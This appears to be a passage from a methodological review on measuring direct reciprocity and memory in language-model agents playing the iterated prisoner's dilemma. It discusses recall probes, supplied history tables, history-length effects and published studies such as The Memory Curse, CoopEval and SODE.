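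Stevens and colleagues then simulated populations of agents that forgot at the rates measured in people. Unconditional defectors took over in 83% of the populations, and only 6.2% of interactions involved cooperation. Tit-for-tat and similar strategies fared badly because they need an accurate memory of the last move. These results depend on which strategies the simulation included, but they suggest that people who reciprocate with many partners may use a rule that relies less on accurate memory.

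One such rule is to remember what type of partner someone is. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare*, Volstorf, Rieskamp and Stevens (2011) had participants play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with each of 20 computer partners. Depending on the group, 20%, 50% or 80% of the partners always defected, and the rest played tit-for-tat. After ten minutes and again after a week, participants remembered the rarer type better, whether it was the cooperators or the defectors. When the types were equally common, participants remembered both about equally well.

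The result depends on a correction for guessing. If 16 of 20 partners are cooperators, a participant who calls everyone a cooperator will identify all the cooperators correctly without remembering any of them. Volstorf and colleagues therefore took each participant's accuracy for a type and subtracted the share of partners that the participant had assigned to that type.

An agent that remembers rare partners better could seem to have a one-sided strategy. If most partners cooperate and the agent remembers only the defectors, it may reliably punish defection while treating everyone else alike. Making cooperation and defection equally common for each partner prevents this.

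Giving people a memory task can also change the strategy they appear to use. *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Milinski and Wedekind, 1998) had half the participants do such a task between rounds. According to Stevens and colleagues, participants without the task seemed to consider the last two moves, while those with it used a simpler rule resembling tit-for-tat. *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners* summarises the experiment as showing that the memory task made people more generous.

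Forgetting can look like generosity. *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation* reports that people cooperated more and reciprocated less in larger groups. The best of six statistical models of their choices included fading memory of partners' moves but no increase in kindness, though it was only slightly better than the second-best.

The evidence on memory load is mixed. *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations* (Mieth, Bell and Buchner, 2016) reports no effect, as its title indicates, but the kind of load may matter. *The importance of working memory updating in the Prisoner's dilemma* (2015) found that having to update other information impaired people's use of strategies, while only holding it in mind did not. This fits the key-value view, since a reciprocator has to keep replacing each partner's old move with the new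 one.

### Asking without prompting

With a language model, the experimenter can ask a recall question, such as "What did Ana do the last time you met her?", in one copy of the record and ask for the decision in another. The agent then decides without having seen the recall question or its own answer.

If the experimenter asked both questions in one conversation, the first answer could affect the second. An agent that just copies the last move in its text would cooperate after writing "Ana cooperated", and so look like a direct reciprocator. If the order were reversed, an agent that had just defected against Ana might infer that she deserved it.

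Human participants can't be copied, so an experiment has to test their memory either before or after they make their decisions. In *Does collaborative remembering serve a directive function?*, Abel (2025) tested participants' memory after they had encountered cooperators and cheaters but before they made their final decisions. That order suited her question of whether remembering together with others guides later choices, but it would not suit a test of what an agent does unprompted.

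Each probe should ask about only one partner. Llama 4 Maverick's performance collapsed when it had to report 46 keys instead of two, which suggests that asking about every partner at once could make an agent's memory for Ana seem worse than it is.

A percentage of correct answers is hard to interpret because guessing contributes to it. A better measure has the same form as the degree of reciprocity:

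M = P(agent answers "cooperated" | Ana cooperated) − P(agent answers "cooperated" | Ana defected)

An agent with perfect recall scores 1, while one that always answers "cooperated" or answers at random scores 0. Mieth and colleagues used a more elaborate statistical model to separate memory from guessing, and found that people tended to guess that trustworthy-looking partners had cooperated. An agent might make similar guesses from names, which is another reason to rotate them.

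We can now separate memory from willingness. As in the lag design, forgetting shrinks the agent's response in proportion to its chance of remembering, which M estimates. If p and q describe how the agent responds when it remembers, the difference that Ana's last move makes to its cooperation rate, R, is

R = M × (p − q)

Dividing R by M gives p − q, which is how strongly the agent reciprocates when it remembers.

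### Supplying a correct table

The experimenter can also remove the need to remember. In the supplied-table condition, the prompt includes a correct list of each partner's last move. An agent that was forgetful should now respond to the right partner, while the choices of an indifferent agent should hardly change.

*Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* used a similar method with people. Players were prevented from relying on their own memories and were shown a set amount of the others' past behaviour. Cooperation rose sharply when they went from seeing no history to seeing a minimal one.

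The table has to list every partner in random order. If Ana's row always came last, a copier would repeat her move and appear to have recovered its memory. The table may also change behaviour by drawing attention to past moves, or by suggesting that the experimenter wants the agent to use them. A control table of the same size could list something irrelevant, such as the round when the agent first met each partner. This would show the effect of adding a table but not of highlighting the moves, so some ambiguity remains.

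Adding a correct table doesn't guarantee that the agent will use its values. For a model prone to proactive interference, Ana's row is one more update after many others. The models in *Unable to Forget* often failed even though the latest values came after all the outdated ones. The experimenter should repeat the recall probe with the table in place. If recall is still poor, the table can replace the record entirely, but this removes the history that a tally-keeping agent would use.

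Wang and Sun found a less drastic remedy. They inserted an invented exchange in which a user asked for the current values and the assistant answered, then presented the remaining updates as a new task. With 150 values per key, Gemini 2.0 Flash became as accurate as it had been with 30 to 45. Putting the table after a similar break might help an agent use it.

### Two agents with the same choices

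Suppose an experimenter prepares 100 records, and Ana's last move is cooperation in half of them. For each record, one copy asks what Ana did last and another asks for a decision about her. A response counts as right if it matches her last move, as tit-for-tat would. Two hypothetical agents produce these results:

| Recall | Response | Forgetful agent | Indifferent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 66 | 69 |
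| Right | Wrong | 4 | 29 |
| Wrong | Right | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 26 | 1 |

Each agent responds correctly in 70 cases. If the errors are equally common after cooperation and defection, R is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for both. Without the probes, we couldn't tell the two agents apart.

The forgetful agent recalls Ana's move correctly in 70 cases, so M is also 0.4 and p − q is 0.4/0.4 = 1, which means it reciprocates fully whenever it remembers. When both its recall and its response are wrong, it is repaying Ana for something it mistakenly believes she did. In total, its choice matches its own account of her last move in 92 cases.

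The indifferent agent recalls her move correctly in 98 cases, so M is 0.96, but p − q is only 0.42. In 29 cases, it can report what she did but doesn't respond in kind.

A right response after wrong recall may be luck, or the agent may be following another rule that gives the same answer. For example, an agent that copies Ben will respond correctly to Ana whenever their moves match, so the experimenter should make separate tables for trials where the two moves match and trials where they differ.

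The four cells can be misleading if the agent's memory errors vary from one copy to the next. Suppose the forgetful agent has a 70% chance of using the right move each time it reads a record, independently of what happened in the other copy. In 100 cases, we would expect 49 with both right, 21 with only the recall right, 21 with only the response right and 9 with both wrong. The 21 cases of right recall and wrong response would look like unwillingness, although the agent always repays what it believes Ana did. R and M would still both be 0.4, with a ratio of 1. Repeating the probe with the same record shows whether the agent's errors are stable enough for the cells to separate forgetting from unwillingness.

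The ratio is imprecise when memory is poor. With 100 records and unrelated errors in the two copies, the forgetful agent's estimate of p − q has a 95% margin of about ±0.64. Supplying the table gives a clearer result from the same number of trials. If the forgetful agent then responds correctly in 97 cases and the indifferent one in 71, their values of R are 0.94 and 0.42.

### Knowing a fact and using it

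An agent that answers every probe correctly might still not use that knowledge in its decisions. The question "What did Ana do last time?" specifies which fact to look up, but an agent asked to choose between cooperation and defection might do so without looking up what Ana did. Stevens and colleagues draw the same distinction for people, stating that their experiment tests whether individuals can use tit-for-tat, not whether they do.

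Wang and Sun observed a related gap in language models, which could state something useful for a task without performing the task any better. When asked to work out where the answer was before giving it, the models correctly said that it was at the end of the text, but they retrieved it no more accurately.

The recall probe therefore shows only that information is available to the agent. To show that the agent uses it, the experimenter has to change the information and see whether the decision changes. R does this when the partners' moves are random, as does swapping two partners' names. Combining R with the other two measures distinguishes three reasons why an agent might respond weakly to Ana:

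| Explanation | Recall score M | R with the record only | R with the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot recall her last move | Low | Low | High |
| Can recall it but doesn't look it up | High | Low | High |
| Knows it but doesn't respond to it | High | Low | Low |

The middle row is the hardest to establish, because the agent might have guessed from the table what the experimenter wanted, which could also raise R. One check is to enter a false move for Ana in the table and leave the record unchanged. If the agent's treatment of her follows the false entry, the agent is using it. If its treatment of everyone changes, the table has had a more general effect.

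An agent that keeps a tally may also recall that Ana has just refused and still have a good reason to help her, because she helped it earlier. This puts it in the cell for right recall and wrong response, along with agents whose responses don't depend on what she did. The experimenter should therefore run the test for a tally before concluding that the agent is unwilling to reciprocate.

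## How the length and content of the record distort the result

Suppose an agent has three partners and a record of 6 rounds, and its response to Ana's last move, R, is 0.8. The experimenter then increases the number of partners to twelve and the record to 60 rounds, and R falls to 0.4. The agent also had ten times as much text to read, Ana's last move was probably further back, and the record contained more defections. Any of these changes could have lowered R, so the drop doesn't show that the agent can't keep twelve partners apart.

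Records often grow in experiments that aren't meant to test record length. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, an agent plays 100 rounds with a fixed partner and reads a record of all earlier rounds before each decision. The record covers 5 rounds at the sixth decision and 95 at the ninety-sixth. If the agent behaves differently late in the game, the cause could be the longer record or something the partner did.

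### More history, less cooperation

*The Memory Curse* is a large study of *history length*, the number of past rounds in the agent's record. Seven models played four games against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds. The researchers used nine history lengths from 0 to 80 and ran each combination three times. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the games were:

- a Trust Game, in which two players choose at the same time and earn 10 points each if both cooperate but 4 each if both defect
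- a Public Goods Game, in which three players each keep a point or put it in a pot that grows by half and is split equally
- a Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each claim 2 to 5 points, both receive the lower claim, and whoever claimed less also takes a bonus of 2 from the other. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.

In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the history grew longer. Between histories of 2 and 80 rounds, Mistral-7B's cooperation in the Trust Game fell by 3 percentage points, while GPT-OSS-120B's fell by 85. The other ten combinations are classed as immune. The criterion for immunity was cooperation of 95% or more at every history length, but one of the ten, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the Trust Game, fell to 90% with ten rounds of history.

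In the prisoner's dilemma, only two of the seven models declined. GPT-OSS-20B fell the furthest:

| Past rounds in the record | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation (%) | 99.1 | 92.1 | 84.9 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 16.7 | 12.3 | 20.6 |

Most of the fall from 92.1% to 20.6% happened between three and five rounds. Two extra lines of text are unlikely to overwhelm a language model, so the amount of text is probably not the main cause.

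The content of the record changed along with its length, because the agents' own choices became the history they read later. Defections made up about 8% of the moves in GPT-OSS-20B's games when the agents saw two rounds of history, and about 79% when they saw 80. *The Memory Curse* suggests that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and that both encourage more defection for as long as they stay in the record. They stay for many rounds in a long record, but for only two when the history length is 2.

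The five models whose cooperation did not decline in the prisoner's dilemma cooperated almost 100% of the time at every history length from 1 to 80. Their records therefore contained almost no defections, so the results can't show how these models would treat a partner that defected.

### The same length with a kinder history

To separate the effect of the record's content from that of its length, the researchers kept the Trust Game record at 80 rounds but replaced all but the most recent rounds with invented ones in which both players cooperated. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices and, for comparison, the results for a record of only two rounds, both real.

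| Model | 2 real rounds only | 78 invented, 2 real | 60 invented, 20 real | 80 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 84.0 | 24.8 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 36.3 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8 | 97.4 | 53.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0 | 87.9 | 45.6 | 2.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 45.4 | 29.8 | 34.8 |

All five models cooperated more with 78 invented rounds than with 80 real ones, so a long record does not by itself prevent cooperation. The content of the record had a large effect on four of the models and a modest effect on Mistral-7B.

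However, the invented rounds did more than remove bad history, since all five models also cooperated more with 78 invented rounds and two real ones than with two real rounds alone. A long run of cooperation evidently encourages more cooperation. The test shows that content matters, but it can't rule out an additional effect of length. Measuring that effect would require records of different lengths with the same mix of moves.

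A variation in the Traveler's Dilemma used invented rounds that were either fully cooperative or fully uncooperative, in roughly the same proportions as the original history. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time after a fully cooperative invented history but only 3.1% after a mixed one. Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout-17B always or almost always cooperated in both cases, as they had with their real histories.

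The researchers replaced both players' moves with invented ones, so it's also unclear whose moves made the difference. An agent might cooperate to reward its partner's good conduct, to stay consistent with its own past moves, or because cooperation is the most frequent action in the text. Two further conditions would help distinguish these explanations, one replacing only the partner's moves and the other only the agent's own. If cooperation recovered only when the partner's moves were replaced, that would be evidence that the agent was responding to its partner rather than staying consistent with its own past moves.

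### Unequal memories

The researchers also paired an agent that had 2 rounds of history with a copy of the same model that had 80. In the Trust Game, the agent with the longer history cooperated less in all five models they tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. The gap was largest for Llama-4-Scout-17B, whose cooperation rate was 32.3% with the shorter history and 4.2% with the longer one.

Those two averages limit how strongly the long-memory agent could have been reciprocating. Even if its partner had cooperated in the round before each of its cooperative moves, it would have cooperated after only 4.2/32.3, or 13%, of its partner's cooperative moves, so its degree of reciprocity can't have been much above 0.13. By similar arithmetic, the short-memory agent must have cooperated after at least 29% of its partner's defections. The agent with more history therefore hardly responded to its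 partner's last move and was not a stricter reciprocator, although it may have responded to a tally of older moves.

Results from the three-player Public Goods Game were less consistent. When one GPT-OSS-20B agent with a short history played with two that had long histories, it contributed 37.7% of the time and they contributed 5.0%. With Llama-4-Scout-17B, the figures were 90.7% and 89.8%. Groups of Llama-4-Scout-17B agents with mixed history lengths cooperated slightly more than groups in which every agent had a short history.

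### Answering without written reasoning

In the main experiment, agents wrote out their reasoning before choosing. In a repeat where agents gave only their choice, cooperation often declined less. With 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time in the Trust Game without written reasoning and 6.9% with it.

That example is the most extreme in the study. Averaging the published rates over all 28 combinations shows a smaller drop. Between history lengths of 2 and 80, cooperation fell from 77% to 50% when agents wrote out their reasoning, and from 75% to 60% when they didn't. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate still fell from 96.8% to 25.3% in the prisoner's dilemma. In the Public Goods Game at a history length of 80, Gemma-3-12B contributed 53% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning and never when it didn't.

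Before choosing, an agent reads its own written reasoning as well as the record. If that reasoning lists old defections, they appear again just before the decision. An experimenter should therefore keep the instructions about reasoning the same when varying the record.

### Less cooperation can mean more reciprocity

*The Memory Curse* measures how much agents cooperate, not how strongly they respond to a partner. The two can move in opposite directions. If a player with a reactive strategy faces a copy of itself, its long-run rate of cooperation is

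q / (1 − (p − q))

With p = 0.99 and q = 0.20, the players cooperate 95% of the time and have a degree of reciprocity of 0.79. With p = 0.90 and q = 0.02, they cooperate only 17% of the time, but their degree of reciprocity is higher, at 0.88. The second pair of players forgive less, so they rarely return to cooperating after a defection.

A rise in cooperation is equally ambiguous. The researchers gave Mistral-7B further training on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, 98% of which ended in cooperation. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation then rose from 34.8% to 100% in the Trust Game and from 85.3% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma. The trained model may have become a patient reciprocator or stopped responding to its partner, and the test can't distinguish between the two because copies of the model played each other and always cooperated.

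The study also cannot show whom an agent responds to. In its two-player games, an agent had only one fixed co-player. In the Public Goods Game it had two co-players, but a contribution benefits both equally, so the agent could not reward one and punish the other.

### People with two rounds to go on

People also cooperate less when they see more history, at least beyond a certain point. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, 368 students in Beijing played at least 150 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in groups of eight, with anonymous partners who changed at random after every round. Before each choice, students saw what they and their current partner had done in their last 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 meetings with each other, depending on the session.

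Cooperation was highest with two past meetings, at about 60% in the second half of the game. This was significantly higher than with none or four. Without any history, cooperation eventually fell to about 10%.

The researchers explain the peak by two opposing effects. A longer history of mutual cooperation makes people less likely to betray a partner, but past defections weigh more heavily than past cooperation. They describe the chance that a conditional cooperator cooperates with another as

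(n/L)^(αL) × (1 − σ^L)

where L is the number of past meetings on the screen, n is how many times the partner cooperated in them, α = 0.097 and σ = 0.300. If the partner always cooperated, the chance rises from 91% with two meetings to 99% with four. If the partner cooperated half the time, it falls from 80% to 76%. The effect of a longer record thus depends on what is in it. The researchers chose α and σ to match the groups' overall cooperation rates, so the formula is only a rough guide to individual choices.

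This experiment tells us more than *The Memory Curse* about whom players respond to, because each student had seven partners and students were more likely to cooperate when their current partner had cooperated more in the past. But the current partner's history was already singled out on the screen, so the students did not have to find it themselves.

Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, also kept a separate history for each opponent, but with language-model agents. In their study, 100 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents with assigned personalities could move around a plane and play the prisoner's dilemma with anyone nearby. Cooperation was 90% with no past meetings in the record, 26% with one and 8% with three. When agents had no assigned personality, cooperation mostly persisted.

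The collapse after a single remembered meeting seems to contradict both the human experiment and *The Memory Curse*, where a first round of history usually helped. The difference may be partly because Hishiki and colleagues always included each neighbour's current strategy in the prompt, so even agents with no history knew who was cooperating. Each agent also chose one move for all its neighbours at once, so it could move away from a particular defector but could not defect against that one alone.

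### Histories written by the experimenter

When agents' own choices create the record, a small change in behaviour can grow over hundreds of rounds. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, avoided this by writing the history themselves. They gave each model every possible outcome of the last round and asked for its next move 50 times per outcome, then did the same for the last two rounds. From the answers, they worked out each model's strategy for each length of history.

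Claude Sonnet 4 always cooperated after mutual cooperation when it had one round of history. When it had two, it defected after mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the earlier round. The other four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B) cooperated after mutual cooperation whatever had happened in the earlier round.

A memory failure is unlikely to explain Claude's change, since two rounds are easy to read. The longer record included an older offence that Claude could respond to. An experimenter who looked only at Claude's response to the partner's last move might mistake the change for weaker reciprocity.

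### Changing one thing at a time

Pal and colleagues' method of writing the record also lets experimenters vary length, distance, number of partners and share of defections separately. In each of the table's four matched records, the agent decides how to treat Ana in round 9.

| Round | Baseline | Ana's act further back | More partners | More defections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ben D | Ben D | Dan C | Ben D |
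| 2 | Cleo D | **Ana C** | Eve D | Cleo D |
| 3 | Ben D | Ben C | Dan D | Ben D |
| 4 | Cleo C | Cleo D | Eve C | Cleo D |
| 5 | Ben C | Ben D | Ben D | Ben D |
| 6 | **Ana C** | Cleo C | **Ana C** | **Ana C** |
| 7 | Cleo C | Cleo C | Cleo C | Cleo C |
| 8 | Ben D | Ben D | Ben D | Ben D |

All four records have eight moves and end with the same two moves. In the second, Ana's act is 7 rounds back, compared with 3 in the baseline. The third has five partners instead of three, and the fourth has six defections instead of four. The order of the older moves also varies between the records, so the experimenter should build many sets of these records with the older moves in random order and average the results.

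Each record needs a counterpart in which Ana defected. Changing only her move would change the number of defections, so the experimenter swaps it with one of Ben's defections from before round 8. R is the agent's cooperation rate in the originals minus its rate in the counterparts. As before, an agent that copies the latest move scores 0 and one that reciprocates directly with a perfect memory scores 1, whichever record the experimenter uses.

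A hypothetical agent might produce these results:

| Record | Cooperation after Ana's C | Cooperation after Ana's D | R | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 20% | 0.6 | 50% |
| Ana's act further back | 80% | 20% | 0.6 | 50% |
| More partners | 65% | 35% | 0.3 | 50% |
| More defections | 65% | 5% | 0.6 | 35% |

Extra partners halve this agent's response to Ana's conduct without changing its average cooperation. Extra defections make the agent less cooperative in general, but it responds to Ana's conduct as strongly as before. An experimenter who measured only average cooperation would miss the first effect and could mistake the second for a loss of reciprocity.

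To test the effect of length alone, the experimenter can add neutral text before round 1 of the baseline. This increases the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads, without adding moves or moving Ana's act further from the decision. In the other comparisons, the experimenter should check that the records have the same number of tokens, because some names take more tokens than others.

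Some factors can't be changed without changing others. With a fixed number of rounds, adding partners means fewer moves from each. Doubling the number of rounds while keeping half of the moves uncooperative doubles the number of defections. The factors may also interact. For example, an agent might cope with five partners or with a distant act, but not with both. Testing every combination of two lengths, two distances, two numbers of partners and two shares of defections takes 16 kinds of record.

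The layout of the record should stay the same throughout. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that changing the format of an agent's persona, but not its content, could shift GPT-5.2's cooperation by 76 percentage points in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The order of the rounds matters too. Hishiki and colleagues list the most recent meeting first, so an agent that copied the last move in an opponent's history would be copying the oldest one.

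### When software decides what the agent reads

Agents that run for a long time can't always reread their whole record, so their developers use software to shorten it. A test then measures the model and this software together.

The simplest method is to cut off old rounds, as *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* does by keeping only the last ten. With several partners, this can remove exactly the move that the agent needs. If each round features one of N partners at random, the chance that Ana appears in the last W rounds is

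1 − (1 − 1/N)^W

With W = 10, the chance that the record still contains Ana's last move is 98% for three partners, 65% for ten and 40% for twenty. Even a perfect reciprocator would therefore have an R of only about 0.40 with twenty partners, because in the other 60% of cases it has no information about Ana. An experimenter might conclude that the model confuses its partners when the software had deleted her move.

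A summary can keep older information but may leave out who did what. Given only "Most partners have been helpful", a direct reciprocator would treat everyone alike, as if it practised generalized reciprocity. "Ana is usually reliable" identifies her but omits her latest move. If the model writes the summary, its interpretation can also affect later decisions. Hishiki and colleagues found that their agents' written reasoning about past meetings became more negative as the history grew longer, and a summary could preserve that negativity after the original moves were no longer in the record.

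Keeping separate notes for each partner solves the problem of finding the right history, but it can bring back the original confound. If the software loads only Ana's notes when the agent meets her, the latest move in the text is Ana's own, so the test can't detect copying, just as with a single partner. The combined system responds to the right partner, but the software has chosen that partner, so the result is not evidence that the model can do so. Loading every partner's notes in random order lets the test detect copying again.

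The experimenter can find out where a response gets lost by saving the exact text the model received before each decision. Suppose Ana's last move survived in half of the summaries, and R is 0.9 when it survived and 0 when it didn't, which makes R 0.45 overall. The summaries are then responsible for most of the loss. This comparison works only if the software is equally likely to keep cooperation and defection. If it records only defections, a missing note about Ana is a sign that she cooperated.

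The experimenter can avoid that problem by changing Ana's last move in a random half of the notes. This change measures how the model uses the notes it receives. Repeating the test with the full record and no memory software shows how the model responds when it has to find Ana's move itself.

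## What experiments with language-model agents have shown

None of the experiments described here puts several scripted partners in one record and then makes the agent wait before responding to one of them. But each includes part of such a test, such as changing partners, opponents of a known type, neighbours that play at random, or a baseline that removes shared history. Reanalysing some of the existing data might show whom an agent reciprocates.

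### The same partner or a new one each round

Agents cooperate much less when their partners change every round, even if they can read what each new partner has recently done. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash in the same four games as *The Memory Curse*. In one condition, agents kept the same partners throughout. In two others, partners changed at random after every round, and the prompt included the next partner's recent rounds. One of these two also included the histories of that partner's earlier partners. Records went back three rounds in every condition, and the prompt gave an 80% chance of another round after each one.

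The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Game | Single round | Same partners | New partners, short history | New partners, detailed history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Public Goods Game | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
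| Trust Game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| **Average** | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

Direct reciprocity would cause a drop like this, because agents that change partners rarely get to repay the one that helped them. But copying recent moves would also cause a drop, because rematching spreads a copied defection through the group, much as crosstalk did in Reiter and colleagues' model, while in a fixed pair it stays between the two players.

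The agents may also be poor at *indirect reciprocity*, helping someone because they have helped others. This is the main way to sustain cooperation when partners keep changing. Tewolde and colleagues add that free-riding may be easier to get away with among strangers, and that a few defectors could spoil everyone's interactions.

The researchers also calculated how often agents cooperated after each possible move by the co-player. With a single fixed co-player, these rates can't rule out copying. In the conditions with new partners, agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against co-players that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with co-players that had just cooperated than with co-players that had no history, which seems odd for a reciprocator. However, players lack a history only in the first round, so the comparison is also between the first round and later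 rounds, when the agent may already have met several defectors.

### A record that almost interleaves partners

The prompts used when partners change come close to the interleaved design. In a sample prompt from *CoopEval*, the agent is about to play Agent #10, and its history lists rounds with Agent #10, Agent #6 and Agent #8, from most recent to oldest. The record therefore covers several labelled partners, but the agent's next move affects only one of them.

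Random rematching will sometimes pair an agent with a former partner after it has played somebody else. If an agent had nine possible partners, it would have met its current partner in the last three rounds about 30% of the time. In about 19% of rounds, the two would have met two or three rounds ago but not in the last round. Those rounds include both a delay and an intervening partner, so they could help show whether the agent treats a returning partner according to what that partner did to it.

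The analysis would be difficult because the partners are other language models whose moves depend on what happened to them. The record also includes Agent #10's conduct toward others, so an agent that defects against Agent #10 might be repaying a defection against itself or one against Agent #9. Separating direct from indirect reciprocity would require rounds in which Agent #10 had helped the agent but defected against others, and rounds with the reverse pattern.

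As in Hishiki and colleagues' study, each history lists the most recent round first, and the sample prompt ends with a cooperative move that Agent #9 made three rounds before the decision. An analyst would therefore have to test separately whether the agent copies the most recent move and whether it copies the last move in the prompt.

Agents in the experiment stated a probability for each action, and the software then drew the move from those probabilities. A stated 70% chance of cooperating gives an analyst more information than a single cooperative move, so the analyst would need fewer decisions to detect a small difference in how an agent treats two partners.

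Tewolde and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons agents gave for their choices. It occasionally found reciprocity among these reasons when partners were fixed, mostly for Gemini and Claude, and never when partners changed. This is weak evidence about whom the agents respond to, since an agent can respond to a past move without mentioning reciprocity.

### Fair and exploitative opponents

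*SODE* measures whether an agent treats fair and exploitative opponents differently. Its opponents use zero-determinant strategies, which choose the probability of cooperating after each outcome so as to enforce a fixed linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs. The extortionate versions claim more than an equal share of the gains from cooperation, and the generous versions accept less. Five models with 7 to 12 billion parameters played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of four opponents, two of each kind. The main measure is

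Δ = P(agent cooperates | generous opponent) − P(agent cooperates | extortionate opponent)

A second measure, the conditional cooperation drop, covers only rounds after the agent cooperated. It is the agent's cooperation rate when the opponent also cooperated, minus its rate when the opponent defected.

| Models | Δ | Cooperation drop |
|---|---|---|
| Three reasoning models, average | 0.29 | 0.49 |
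| Two instruction-tuned models, average | −0.03 | −0.07 |

Individual models varied widely around these averages. Among the reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, Δ was 0.53 for Qwen3-8B and 0.02 for Olmo-3-7B-Think. Llama-3.1-8B, an instruction-tuned model, cooperated more often after its opponent had exploited it than after both had cooperated.

Unlike the scores that researchers usually calculate from repeated games, Δ should be zero for an agent that ignores its opponent, whatever the agent's other habits, because the experimenter chooses the type of opponent. The cooperation drop may not be zero for such an agent, since the opponents react to the agent's own moves.

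But neither measure can detect copying, because each game has one opponent and starts with an empty record. An agent that copied the latest move would get a high Δ, because it would tend to settle into cooperation with the generous strategies, which never break off mutual cooperation, and into defection with the extortionate ones, which never break off mutual defection.

A low Δ is also ambiguous, because a model may learn how its opponent plays without using that information to choose its move. When the prompt included a reminder that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total, Qwen3-8B's Δ rose from 0.53 to 0.80. Its written reasoning suggests why. In one round it estimated from the record that its opponent cooperated about half the time, but used this estimate only to compare payoffs within a single round. If p is the opponent's chance of cooperating, cooperation earns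 3p points and defection earns 4p + 1, so defection looks better whatever the value of p.

*SODE* also tests indirect reciprocity in a single round, giving the agent a stranger's public score and a short history. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and instruction-tuned models 37 points more. The history always matched the score, so a high-scoring stranger's history consisted mostly of cooperation. An agent that repeated the most common move in the text would also cooperate more with high scorers. Adding a second stranger with the opposite history, and asking about only one of them, would distinguish reciprocity from copying.

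Only the group test combines information about several partners in one record. In this test, five agents play each other and see the anonymous counts described earlier. Reasoning models cooperated more when two of the five agents had instructions to keep cooperating. The other three may have been passing on help to other agents, repaying the two cooperators within each match, or following the most common action in the counts. Looking only at matches between the three agents without the instruction would rule out direct repayment.

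### One move for all neighbours

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* compares nine models with people who played a prisoner's dilemma on a network. In one version, 625 players each had four neighbours on a grid. Before every round, an agent read what its neighbours had done and earned in the previous round, then chose a single move that applied to all of them. As in the Public Goods Game, the agent could not reward one player and punish another, so its choices cannot show whether it responded differently to different partners.

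The study shows why a realistic cooperation rate is poor evidence of realistic reciprocity. Llama 4 came closest to the human average, and on the grid its agents cooperated 29% of the time, compared with 37% for people. But the agents responded differently to their neighbours. After they had cooperated, their rate of cooperating again at a given level of neighbour cooperation typically differed from people's by about 40 percentage points. After defecting, they responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite direction from people.

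In a control condition, the researchers rewired the network every round, so agents kept getting new neighbours. In this condition, an agent's response to the previous round's moves could not be direct reciprocity, because it reached players who had not made those moves. If agents responded more strongly in the fixed network than in the rewired one, that would suggest they care whether the same neighbours will receive their next move, but it wouldn't show that they can tell one neighbour from another.

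The researchers also replaced 20% of the agents with players that chose at random, to see whether this made the population behave more like people. An agent on the grid would have 0.8 random neighbours on average, so an analyst could run a regression on those neighbours' moves to estimate how strongly agents respond to one neighbour's last move, without the confounding that responsive partners create. If agents could also choose a separate move for each neighbour, the same network could test direct reciprocity.

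### An opponent that changes its strategy

Changing an opponent's strategy mid-game can also show what an agent responds to. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) ran a tournament in which language models played the prisoner's dilemma against 240 classical strategies. In a separate experiment, one strategy replaced another partway through a game. Ten people also played against opponents that switched strategies.

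| Players | Rounds to adapt | Cooperation after the switch | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.4 | 62.3% | 3.76 |
| Best-performing model | 3.7 | 66.8% | 4.01 |

In these figures and in the abstract, the model adapts faster than people, but the introduction says that models adapt more slowly. The text also says that people cooperated more in the long run after the switch, but in the table they cooperated less. The game pays at most 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so a player who cooperates in 66.8% of rounds can average no more than 3.66 points. The listed payoff of 4.01 is therefore impossible if it covers the same rounds. These contradictions, and a sample of only ten people, make the comparison between people and models unreliable.

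Even a sound measurement of how quickly an agent adapts couldn't show whom it is responding to, because each record contained only one opponent. Speed indicates how far back the agent looks. An agent that copies its opponent's latest move adapts after one round, while one whose chance of cooperating equals the share of cooperation in its opponent's last ten moves needs five rounds of defection to fall from 100% to 50%.

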